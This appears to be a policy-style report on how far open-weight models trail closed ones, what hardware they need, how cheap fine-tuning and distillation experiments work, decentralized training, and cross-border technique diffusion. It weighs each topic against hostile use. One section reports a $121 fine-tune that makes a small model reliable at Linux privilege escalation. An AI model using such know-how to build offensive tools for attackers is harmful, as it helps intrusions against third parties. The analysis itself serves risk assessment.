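The most likely explanation for the difference between public and private tests is that open-model developers tune their models harder to the public ones, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch says its own lag may be too short for this reason. But the lag on private tests could also be too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve slightly broken versions. OpenAI has also had access to problems from one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could make closed models look better than they are. The longer lag is probably the better guide to hostile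 use, because an attacker's target won't be on any public leaderboard, though I wouldn't treat it as accurate to the month.

The gap also depends on the ability being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Benchmarks also go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked back at Llama 2 from 2023 using four tests that defined the frontier at the time, most of them simple question sets. Today's best open and closed models would all score near the top of such tests, so the gap would seem to vanish.

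A model's token budget can affect its results more than whether it is open or closed. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take humans 3.1 hours when Lyptus allowed it two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it allowed ten million. Lyptus found that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag between open and closed models. Comparisons may still be fair when open and closed models get the same budget. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens on a larger set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. But an attacker who runs a cheap open model with a large budget could do better than a test with a modest budget suggests.

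All the measurements leave out closed models that only their developers can use. Raschka and Epoch both note that developers may reach a given score well before they release a model. The lag is longer when counted from that moment, but the extra time is of little use to outside defenders, who can't start preparing until they get access to the model or at least hear about it.

### What fits on a desktop card

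Anyone can download Kimi K3, but very few people can run it at home. The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs

30 × 10⁹ × 4 / 8 = 15 × 10⁹ bytes, or 15 gigabytes.

According to Willison (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Ergo has 1.1 trillion. The last column below shows the number of Nvidia RTX 5090s, gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500 in August 2025.

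| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Cards for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical desktop model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

Real memory use is higher. For a typical 4-bit model, Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 gigabytes to keep track of 8,000 tokens of text, and about 2 gigabytes for the supporting software. The 30-billion-parameter model then needs about 25 gigabytes, which is borderline for a 24-gigabyte card but fits easily on an RTX 5090. But reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, which takes about 16 gigabytes to keep track of. The model would then not fit on the 5090 unless the user also compressed this working memory.

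Four A100s, the typical hardware for a university paper, have at most 320 gigabytes of memory, so they couldn't hold any of the three large models either. An adversary with some money could rent a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips to run Ergo, or three such servers to run Kimi K3. Paying a hosting company by the token is easier, but someone else can then monitor the traffic.

Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models of that size and another to the scores of frontier models, then measured the distance between the lines. The size limit was 28 billion parameters, or 40 billion once the RTX 5090 was available. The lag averaged 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where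 people vote for the better of two answers. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, which has no fixed questions to train on, is consistent with that. Epoch's list of findings on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for gaming cards. The cyber lags can't replace one, because V4-Pro, at least, is far too big to run on a single card. Someone limited to a desktop probably waits longer than AISI's four to seven months for a given cyber skill, but how much longer is unknown.

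Models of a given ability have also been shrinking. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Puri (2026) averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks for over 5,000 open models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, then examined how big a model had to be to pass a given average at different dates. The size needed to pass 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A drop from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion, for example, would shrink the model's weights, stored at 4 bits each, from 35 gigabytes to 3.5, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

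The trend is convincing and agrees with Epoch's results for gaming cards, but the exact tenfold rate is less certain. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the figure probably describes 2024 to early 2025, although the paper dates from January 2026. A score of 35% was also modest when the best model on the leaderboard had 52%. Puri defined the required size as the 25th percentile among all models that passed, rather than the smallest, so the required size falls if people upload many small models that pass, even when the smallest one hasn't shrunk. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests.

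### Whose models set the lag

Companies make nearly all the models behind these figures. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models since 2023 lists releases from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI, and none from a university alone. Moonshot is small compared with OpenAI, and Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, says it competes with "far, far fewer resources". Still, a typical university group couldn't train a model on this scale. Epoch estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, enough to keep four A100s busy for about 600 years.

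Universities contributed to a few of the models in the data. Epoch credits Tsinghua University alongside Z.ai for GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, but not for the later GLM models. Its list of models for gaming cards includes Vicuna-13B, from a group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and s1-32B, from Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the company Contextual AI. Both groups built their models from a company's open weights.

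The lags therefore measure how quickly companies publish weights that match the frontier. University research may have shortened them, since companies read academic papers, but these measurements don't separate that contribution from the companies' own work. Comparing a small group's model with the one it started from is a fairer test of what the group adds. In Epoch's data, s1-32B scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, against 47% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, the model it was built from.

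## What low-budget training experiments have reproduced

The Stanford model s1-32B came from one of a series of experiments in which small teams trained a company's open-weight model a little further, for a few hundred dollars or less. The reported prices are mostly right, but they cover only the last step of training. The resulting models match frontier models on far fewer tasks than readers would expect from press reports, which have presented some of them as cheap copies.

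### Alpaca and its critics

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) set the pattern for low-budget training experiments. The researchers started from Meta's LLaMA 7B, which could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. They used 175 human-written instructions and answers to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 more, for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 blind, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

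That is thin evidence, because five students judged their own model on tasks such as writing emails, and the team conceded that the evaluation was limited. Alpaca often got facts wrong, for example giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The group later shut down its public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley then tested whether such models had caught up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models barely improved, and some scores fell. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized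 style, and raters without expertise missed the errors.

The same group had more success with a narrower goal. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of encyclopedic facts, and a model trained only on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Using a larger base model also helped far more than adding imitation data. Both findings favor an attacker who needs only one skill and can download a strong model to build on.

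### Cheap reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later, *Sky-T1* described a similar model from NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley. The team collected solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, discarded the wrong ones and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tidy up the rest. That left about 17,000 examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450.

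Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students, up from 16.7% before the training and slightly above the 40.0% the team reported for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, its score rose from 45.5% to 56.8%, still well below o1-preview's 75.2%.

A second Berkeley project used no teacher model. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, with a program to check the answers, to train small Qwen2.5 models to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. One of the models had 3 billion parameters and was trained on two GPUs. Pan wrote that the team had reproduced R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, "in the CountDown game". The project showed that the same method works on one kind of puzzle, although The Independent's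 headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, makes it sound like a copy of R1.

The method doesn't always work on small models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model made its answers longer and more repetitive but didn't improve its AIME results. A later attempt with a model of the same size specialized in math reached 22.3%.

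### s1, step by step

Stanford's s1 (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cost even less to train than Sky-T1. The team began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from a collection of online math problems, and the team added some of its own, including questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model then wrote its reasoning and an answer for each question.

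Most of the remaining work was removing questions. Discarding failed requests and badly formatted text left 51,581. The team then had two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt every question, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the answers, and dropped any question that either model solved, which left 24,496. After Claude sorted these by field, the team repeatedly picked a field at random and drew a question from it, favoring those that had needed long reasoning, until it had 1,000 questions from 50 fields. Only 53.6% of Gemini's answers to these were correct, but the team kept the wrong ones because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

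Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. When running the model, the team used budget forcing to control how long it reasoned. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. If the model reasons for too long, the software ends the reasoning and makes it answer.

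The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. After fine-tuning it solved 15, and with budget forcing it solved 17, one fewer than Gemini, its teacher model. The choice of examples mattered, since a model trained on 1,000 random ones solved only 11. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, and the resulting model solved 16, compared with 15 for the model trained on the selected 1,000 under the same conditions.

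Seven H100-hours cost about $20 at the rental price of $2.50–3 an hour that *PostTrainBench* (2026) assumes. The base model cost vastly more. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 gives up to 18 trillion tokens of training data, so by the 6ND formula the 32-billion-parameter model took

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is about 2.4 million H100-hours. At the same rental price, those hours would cost $6–7 million, roughly 350,000 times as much as Stanford's fine-tuning run, not counting salaries, data or failed experiments.

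Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that their examples only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats this as established, describing reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights". Still, the original model did not catch up with the fine-tuned s1 even when the team let it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer.

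### How scores fall with size

The Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show how much of R1's ability can be kept in models small enough to fit on a desktop graphics card. DeepSeek fine-tuned them all on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterward. The table gives their scores and R1's, and the memory each model's weights need at 4 bits per parameter. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

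| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

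The 32-billion-parameter student loses 7 points on AIME and 9 on GPQA Diamond, a modest drop for a model that fits on one card. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but its GPQA Diamond score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Judging these models by MATH alone would badly underestimate how much ability a model loses when it is shrunk.

NovaSky saw only modest gains when it trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek got better results at those sizes with about 47 times as many examples, so smaller models may need more examples, although the two teams' data also differed in other ways. DeepSeek also found that training a student model on a teacher model's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the student of the same size scored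 72.6%.

Small differences in AIME scores mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reran the distilled models with different random seeds, which control the model's choice among likely words. The smallest student's score ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, so the drop in scores for smaller models is real, but Sky-T1's three-point lead over o1-preview could easily be luck. The starting score is also uncertain, since NovaSky measured 16.7% and Stanford 26.7% for the same Qwen model.

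### How much computing power distillation saves

Four A100s running at 40% of their peak speed could train the 32-billion-parameter student on the 4 billion tokens of text generated by R1 in about 18 days. Generating the text would take less computation, but R1's weights are slightly too big to fit in the memory of four A100s, even at 4 bits per weight, so a small group would need a larger server or an account with a company that runs the model.

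Epoch AI uses these students to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation can replace. The saving appears to be several orders of magnitude on MATH but is only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. Two other cases cover a broader range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. That sixfold saving is an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The first case measures tokens and the second measures parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch concludes that the overall saving is several-fold but acknowledges that this is a weak guess.

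DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 had generated, whereas the essay also says that DeepSeek used distillation in the strict sense, which trains on the teacher's probabilities. The difference matters because outside customers of a commercial model usually get only the finished text.

Epoch gives several reasons why distillation might help less than the benchmarks suggest. Small student models lose breadth, and Epoch would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Developers may tune student models to particular tests. Frontier vendors can withhold their best models or sell them only to selected customers. Teaching a model to act in many different environments probably still takes large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of these limits matter less to a criminal who needs a model for only one task.

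### A hacking skill for $121

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (March 2026) is the closest of these experiments to hostile use. It concerns Linux privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary user account gains full control of the machine. The base model, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, succeeded in 40.8% of 120 runs, each limited to 20 rounds of actions. Fine-tuning on examples raised that to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning to 93.3%. The training cost about $121.

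Each success then cost about a fifth of a cent, 83 times less than with Claude Opus 4.7, so the savings would cover the cost of training after roughly 700 successes. The model runs on the user's own hardware, so no information about the target leaves it. This protects confidential data when a company tests its own systems, but it also means that no vendor sees an intruder's attack.

This is good evidence that a small budget can turn a weak open model into a reliable tool for a narrow and potentially harmful task. Privilege escalation suits the method well because, as in Countdown, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. But it is only one stage of an intrusion, and the attacker must already have an account on the machine. Real systems will also differ from those in a fixed benchmark.

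### Pretraining a large model in public

All of these teams relied on a company's base model. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, is trying to build its own large base model. Open Athena, which works on the project with Stanford, announced the training run in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute. Open Athena expected pretraining to finish on December 1, 2026.

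Stanford's Marin project is training a 535-billion-parameter model on eleven Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, or 792 GPUs, for about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is around two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and would take four A100s about 170 years. So a university group can pretrain at the scale of a mid-sized developer if someone gives it the chips.

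Marin also publishes its code, data recipe and failed experiments while training is under way. The team first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, to predict how the large one would behave. This work used only about 1% of the main run's compute and revealed an instability that the team fixed before the main run. A state with a few hundred suitable chips could avoid some expensive mistakes by reading such records, though a criminal group would find the finished weights more useful.

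### Training over the internet

Developers can also avoid the cost of a data center by connecting computers in different places. But the chips have to keep exchanging updates, normally several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. At 16 bits per parameter, the updates from one training step of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes, which would take 3.2 hours to upload at 100 megabits per second.

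Machines can get around this by communicating less often. Each one trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps and then shares only the total change. They can also compress what they send, and slides from Hugging Face describe doing this by approximating each large matrix of corrections as the product of two thin ones. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, while two thin matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows, have about a million between them. Each machine keeps whatever the approximation lost and adds it to its next message, so errors don't build up. Hugging Face puts the saving at 10 to 100 times. With a 64-fold saving, the machine in the example would upload for three minutes every 100 steps, if training still works well with such infrequent updates.

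Prime Intellect's approach divides the data among machines, and Nous Research has focused on compression. Pluralis Research divides the model, so each machine stores only part of it. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs, and a few machines run by the organizers trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run and compares it with two earlier projects. The compute figures below come from the 6ND formula.

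| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone |

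Covenant-72B appears to be the largest so far, although Consilience was still training when the Covenant paper came out in March 2026. Covenant-72B was competitive with models trained in ordinary data centers, but the strongest model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and only 2 trillion training tokens, the same as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 210 times as much.

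Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs is growing about twentyfold a year. At that rate, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of 2027. Epoch considers training at that scale technically feasible but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips this decade. A 40-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.3 million machines similar to those used for Pluralis-8B.

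These methods reduce networking requirements, but an adversary would still have to obtain the chips. Joining a public run may not help either, because no participant in Pluralis-8B held the complete weights. A state with several modest data centers could benefit more, as could the largest companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from big cloud companies that spread one run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches such a run across a dozen sites with ten gigawatts of power.

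### The cost of expertise

Published prices usually leave out the experiments that failed. NovaSky's $450 figure doesn't include its attempts with smaller models, or an earlier mix of math and coding examples that lowered the AIME score from 43.3% to 36.7%. Stanford's comparison run on all 59,000 examples would have cost about $1,000. The s1 paper also had ten authors, several of them leading researchers, who knew which experiments to try. Someone who repeats their work can skip most of the trial and error because the code, data and weights are public.

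A hostile group with a new goal would have to make more of these decisions itself, though AI agents can now do part of the work. In *PostTrainBench*, agents received a base model, a benchmark and up to about $30 of GPU time, and had to improve the model's score. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a training plan that took too long, revised it, and raised a 4-billion-parameter Google model from 0% to 37.3% on a programming test. The run took just over nine hours and cost $4.62 in Claude fees. The 0% starting score exaggerates the gain, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. The agent could also measure its progress on a ready-made test, which an adversary may not have.

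These experiments don't show how many similar attempts failed, since failures are rarely published. They also don't establish that a small team can add knowledge the base model lacks. The gains were largest in math and other tasks with checkable answers, and smaller on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. An adversary who fine-tunes an open model can therefore expect to improve narrow skills that build on what the model already knows, but has less reason to expect expertise in a field that its developer left out of the training data.

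Before releasing Alpaca's code and data, Taori and colleagues recognized that publishing the training recipe would show bad actors what was possible, but thought it would also alert defenders. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the code and data added little risk because the method was so simple. The method still required a strong pretrained model, which academics had lacked until Meta released LLaMA.

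## Which techniques and researchers have crossed to rival developers

Cheap fine-tuning depends on strong base models, and the companies that release those models also borrow techniques from outside researchers. Chinese developers of open-weight models publish long technical reports that name their methods and cite the sources. A reader can list the components in a report, follow each citation to the first publication, and count the months until the developer used that component. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis did the first part of this for Kimi K3, tracing one component back through three earlier designs.

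A cited paper may be dated years after its technique became public. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites a 2024 journal article for rotary position embedding, but the preprint had been public since April 2021. Tracing techniques through citations also reveals only what a developer chooses to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about their methods, so this evidence shows Chinese companies borrowing from American ones far more often than the reverse.

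### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

An optimizer is the algorithm that sets how much each parameter changes after a batch of training text. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together, whereas AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon keeps a running average of recent corrections, a matrix M that can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the correction in each direction. A few directions tend to dominate, so Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which makes the correction about equally strong in every direction.

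To do this cheaply, Muon scales the matrix down and then applies a polynomial several times, which changes each strength s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

If two directions start with strengths of 0.8 and 0.1, they have strengths of 0.72 and 0.99 after two rounds, so the difference between them shrinks from eightfold to about 1.4-fold.

According to varunneal, the optimizer Muon came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that it improved sample efficiency by over 30%, meaning a model needs less text to reach a given loss. They compared it with other optimizers on a 124-million-parameter model, which a university group could easily train. Keller Jordan, the lead author, was an independent researcher.

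Less than three months later, on February 24, 2025, Moonshot published a version of Muon for large models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text, and they made two changes. The first was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Without it, some parameters grew too large for the 16-bit number format to represent precisely.

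The second change corrected the size of the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical size of a Muon update is 1/√max(A, B), so a matrix whose longest side is 4,096 gets updates twice as large as one whose longest side is 16,384. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the typical size 0.2 for both. AdamW's updates are close to that size, so developers could keep the settings they had already tuned for AdamW.

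With these changes, Muon reached performance similar to AdamW's with about 52% of the compute. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this training took about 10²³ FLOP, which would take four A100s about six and a half years. A few people with little hardware could invent Muon, but showing that it worked at this scale required a company's resources.

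Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025), a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens using MuonClip, a modified version of Muon that prevents a form of instability in the model's attention layers. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 but left out that fix because its own design already prevented the instability. It also changed the polynomial's coefficients for the last two of ten rounds so that the strengths settle at 1. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), DeepSeek applied Muon separately to each attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens the model uses, and credited Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with validating this variant.

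Western developers got Moonshot's improvements in return. PyTorch, the software library most AI researchers use, now includes Muon, with Jordan's version as the default and Moonshot's size correction as an option. The developers of DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, tested its Muon support by fine-tuning Moonlight, according to a PyTorch post. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a competing optimizer, started from Moonshot's run to estimate whether Muon would scale to Meta's Llama 3 405B, and found that the extra computation would be a bottleneck for a model of that design.

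### Cheaper ways to remember a long text

A language model's attention layers use information from earlier tokens. An ordinary Transformer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and this store (the KV cache) grows with the text. Linear attention saves memory by replacing the cache with one matrix of fixed size, but the model then has to add new information to the matrix without corrupting what is already there.

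*Gated Delta Networks* (2024), by researchers from MIT and Nvidia, combined two ways to manage this. If S is the memory matrix, k the new key and v the new value, the update is

Sₜ = α Sₜ₋₁(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ.

The part with the minus sign erases what the memory currently returns for k, and the last term writes v in its place. When β is 1 and k has length 1, the old value disappears completely. The number α, between 0 and 1, scales down the whole memory, so the model can discard material that is no longer useful.

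About eleven months later, Moonshot extended this design in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), letting each channel of the memory fade at its own rate instead of using one α for everything. Moonshot called the result Kimi Delta Attention and mixed it with more conventional layers. In a test model with 48 billion parameters, this cut the KV cache by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast with a million-token context. Moonshot then built Kimi K3 on it in July 2026.

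In May 2026, Nvidia researchers extended the idea in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. Moonshot's design still used a single number, β, to control both how much to erase and how much to write, while the new design controls them separately. The 2024 design and Moonshot's are both special cases of its general form. The technique went from an American university and chipmaker to a Chinese company and back to the chipmaker in about a year and a half.

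DeepSeek approached the same problem differently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits YOCO, a design that researchers from Microsoft and Tsinghua University published in May 2024. Layers in the upper half of a YOCO model reuse keys and values from the lower half, so most of a long prompt doesn't have to pass through the upper half. DeepSeek changed this so that each upper layer calculates its own keys and values from the lower half's final output. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing, and reading takes nearly half as much computation as before.

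An American company and a Chinese university developed YOCO together, and a Chinese company adopted it, so it is hard to say which border the technique crossed.

DeepSeek-V4 also borrowed a smaller trick, the attention sink. An attention head normally divides its attention among earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1, even when none of them is relevant. The sink adds an extra term to the denominator of each share, so the total can be less than 1. If two tokens each have a raw score of 0, each normally gets half of the attention, but a sink with a score of 3 reduces each share to 1/(1 + 1 + e³), or about 4.5%. DeepSeek cites a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues and a 2025 publication from OpenAI for this technique, so frontier vendors have contributed techniques as well.

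### Techniques that came from China

Zhuiyi, a small company in Shenzhen, developed rotary position embedding, which DeepSeek still uses in V4. The method encodes the order of tokens by rotating pairs of numbers in each token's query and key. A query at position m turns by an angle of mθ and a key at position n by nθ. When the model compares the two, their positions affect the result only through the difference, (m − n)θ, so the distance between two words has the same effect anywhere in a text. Meta used the method in LLaMA, the model behind Stanford's Alpaca, in February 2023, 22 months after Zhuiyi's preprint.

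Chinese companies also give away engineering work. DeepSeek found a way to overlap computation with communication when a model's parts are spread across many chips, which runs models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing methods do. It tested the technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and released the code for Nvidia's. Moonshot AI announced in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it had contributed code to vLLM, a free program for running language models that was first developed at the University of California, Berkeley. The code lets vLLM reuse earlier work on a prompt when running models with Kimi Delta Attention. This helps anyone with enough chips to run Kimi K3, including American startups and people who intend to do harm.

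The dates below give the first public paper or write-up for each technique and the release or report in which another developer used it.

| Technique | First published | Adopter | Date of use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Dec. 2024, Jordan and colleagues | Moonshot, Moonlight | Feb. 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Muon | Dec. 2024, Jordan and colleagues | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 7 months |
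| Muon | Dec. 2024, Jordan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4 | By June 2026 | Up to 18 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | Dec. 2024, MIT and Nvidia | Moonshot, Kimi Linear | Oct. 2025 | Nearly 11 months |
| YOCO | May 2024, Microsoft and Tsinghua | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sept. 2026 | 28 months |
| Rotary position embedding | Apr. 2021, Zhuiyi | Meta, LLaMA | Feb. 2023 | 22 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Oct. 2025, Moonshot | Nvidia, Gated DeltaNet-2 | May 2026 | 7 months |

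These few successes were picked because the adopters documented them, so their average delay would mean little, but the differences between them are informative. Moonshot and DeepSeek could both read about Muon on the same day, yet DeepSeek took far longer to report using it, so access to the paper evidently wasn't what delayed DeepSeek. A developer also has to test a method, adapt it and wait for its next big training run. Nvidia's entry is a research paper, so it doesn't show that the company has put the method into a product.

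### The people on the papers

Author lists show that some of this knowledge passed between people who already worked together. Songlin Yang, an author of *Gated Delta Networks*, is also one of the 59 authors of *Kimi Linear*. Its first author, Yu Zhang, had earlier written a paper with Yang and others on a related kind of linear attention. So Moonshot worked with one of the inventors of the MIT and Nvidia design rather than simply finding it on the internet.

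Jianlin Su, who created rotary position embedding at Zhuiyi, now works at Moonshot and helped write its Muon paper. Jordan and colleagues link to Su's explanations of Muon in their documentation, so the exchange continued after Moonshot adopted the method. Xingcheng Yao, who also helped write the Muon paper, gave the University of California, Los Angeles, as an affiliation and was listed as an author on *Kimi Linear* eight months later. Author lists don't show whether someone changed jobs, did an internship or collaborated remotely, and secrecy rules would affect each of these differently.

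More researchers probably move in the other direction. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and suggests higher pay is part of the reason. Some people do leave frontier developers for companies with less compute, as when OpenAI researchers went to Mistral in France.

The best figures on joint research come from Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They reviewed more than 500 papers that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families and found 242 that needed access to a model's weights, for example to fine-tune or compress it. At least one author came from a university in 87% of the papers and from a company in 50%.

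Researchers at American organizations contributed to about 65% of the papers and those at Chinese organizations to 38%. Both countries had authors on 12% of the papers, so nearly a third of the papers with a Chinese organization also had an American one. A rule that kept such work away from Chinese institutions would have affected many of American researchers' own projects.

The sample has clear biases. Miller and colleagues reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each model family, all from 2019 to 2024 and mostly in English. The sample leaves out research by companies or armed forces that don't publish, although Chinese military researchers have published some work built on Meta's Llama. All eight families also came out before Chinese companies took over much of the open-weight field. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for only 17 of the 258 uses counted (some papers used more than one family),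 compared with 163 for models from American companies, and the same count today could look quite different.

Most of these papers also study or apply existing models, so they are better evidence of who benefits from open weights than of who helps a rival train its next model. A joint paper on compressing Llama, for example, may contain nothing new to Moonshot.

### What secrecy would have cost each side

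Adoption shows that a developer found a technique useful. Anyone arguing that publication was a mistake also has to show that the developer would have done much worse without the technique, and that secrecy would have harmed the rival more than the country keeping the secret.

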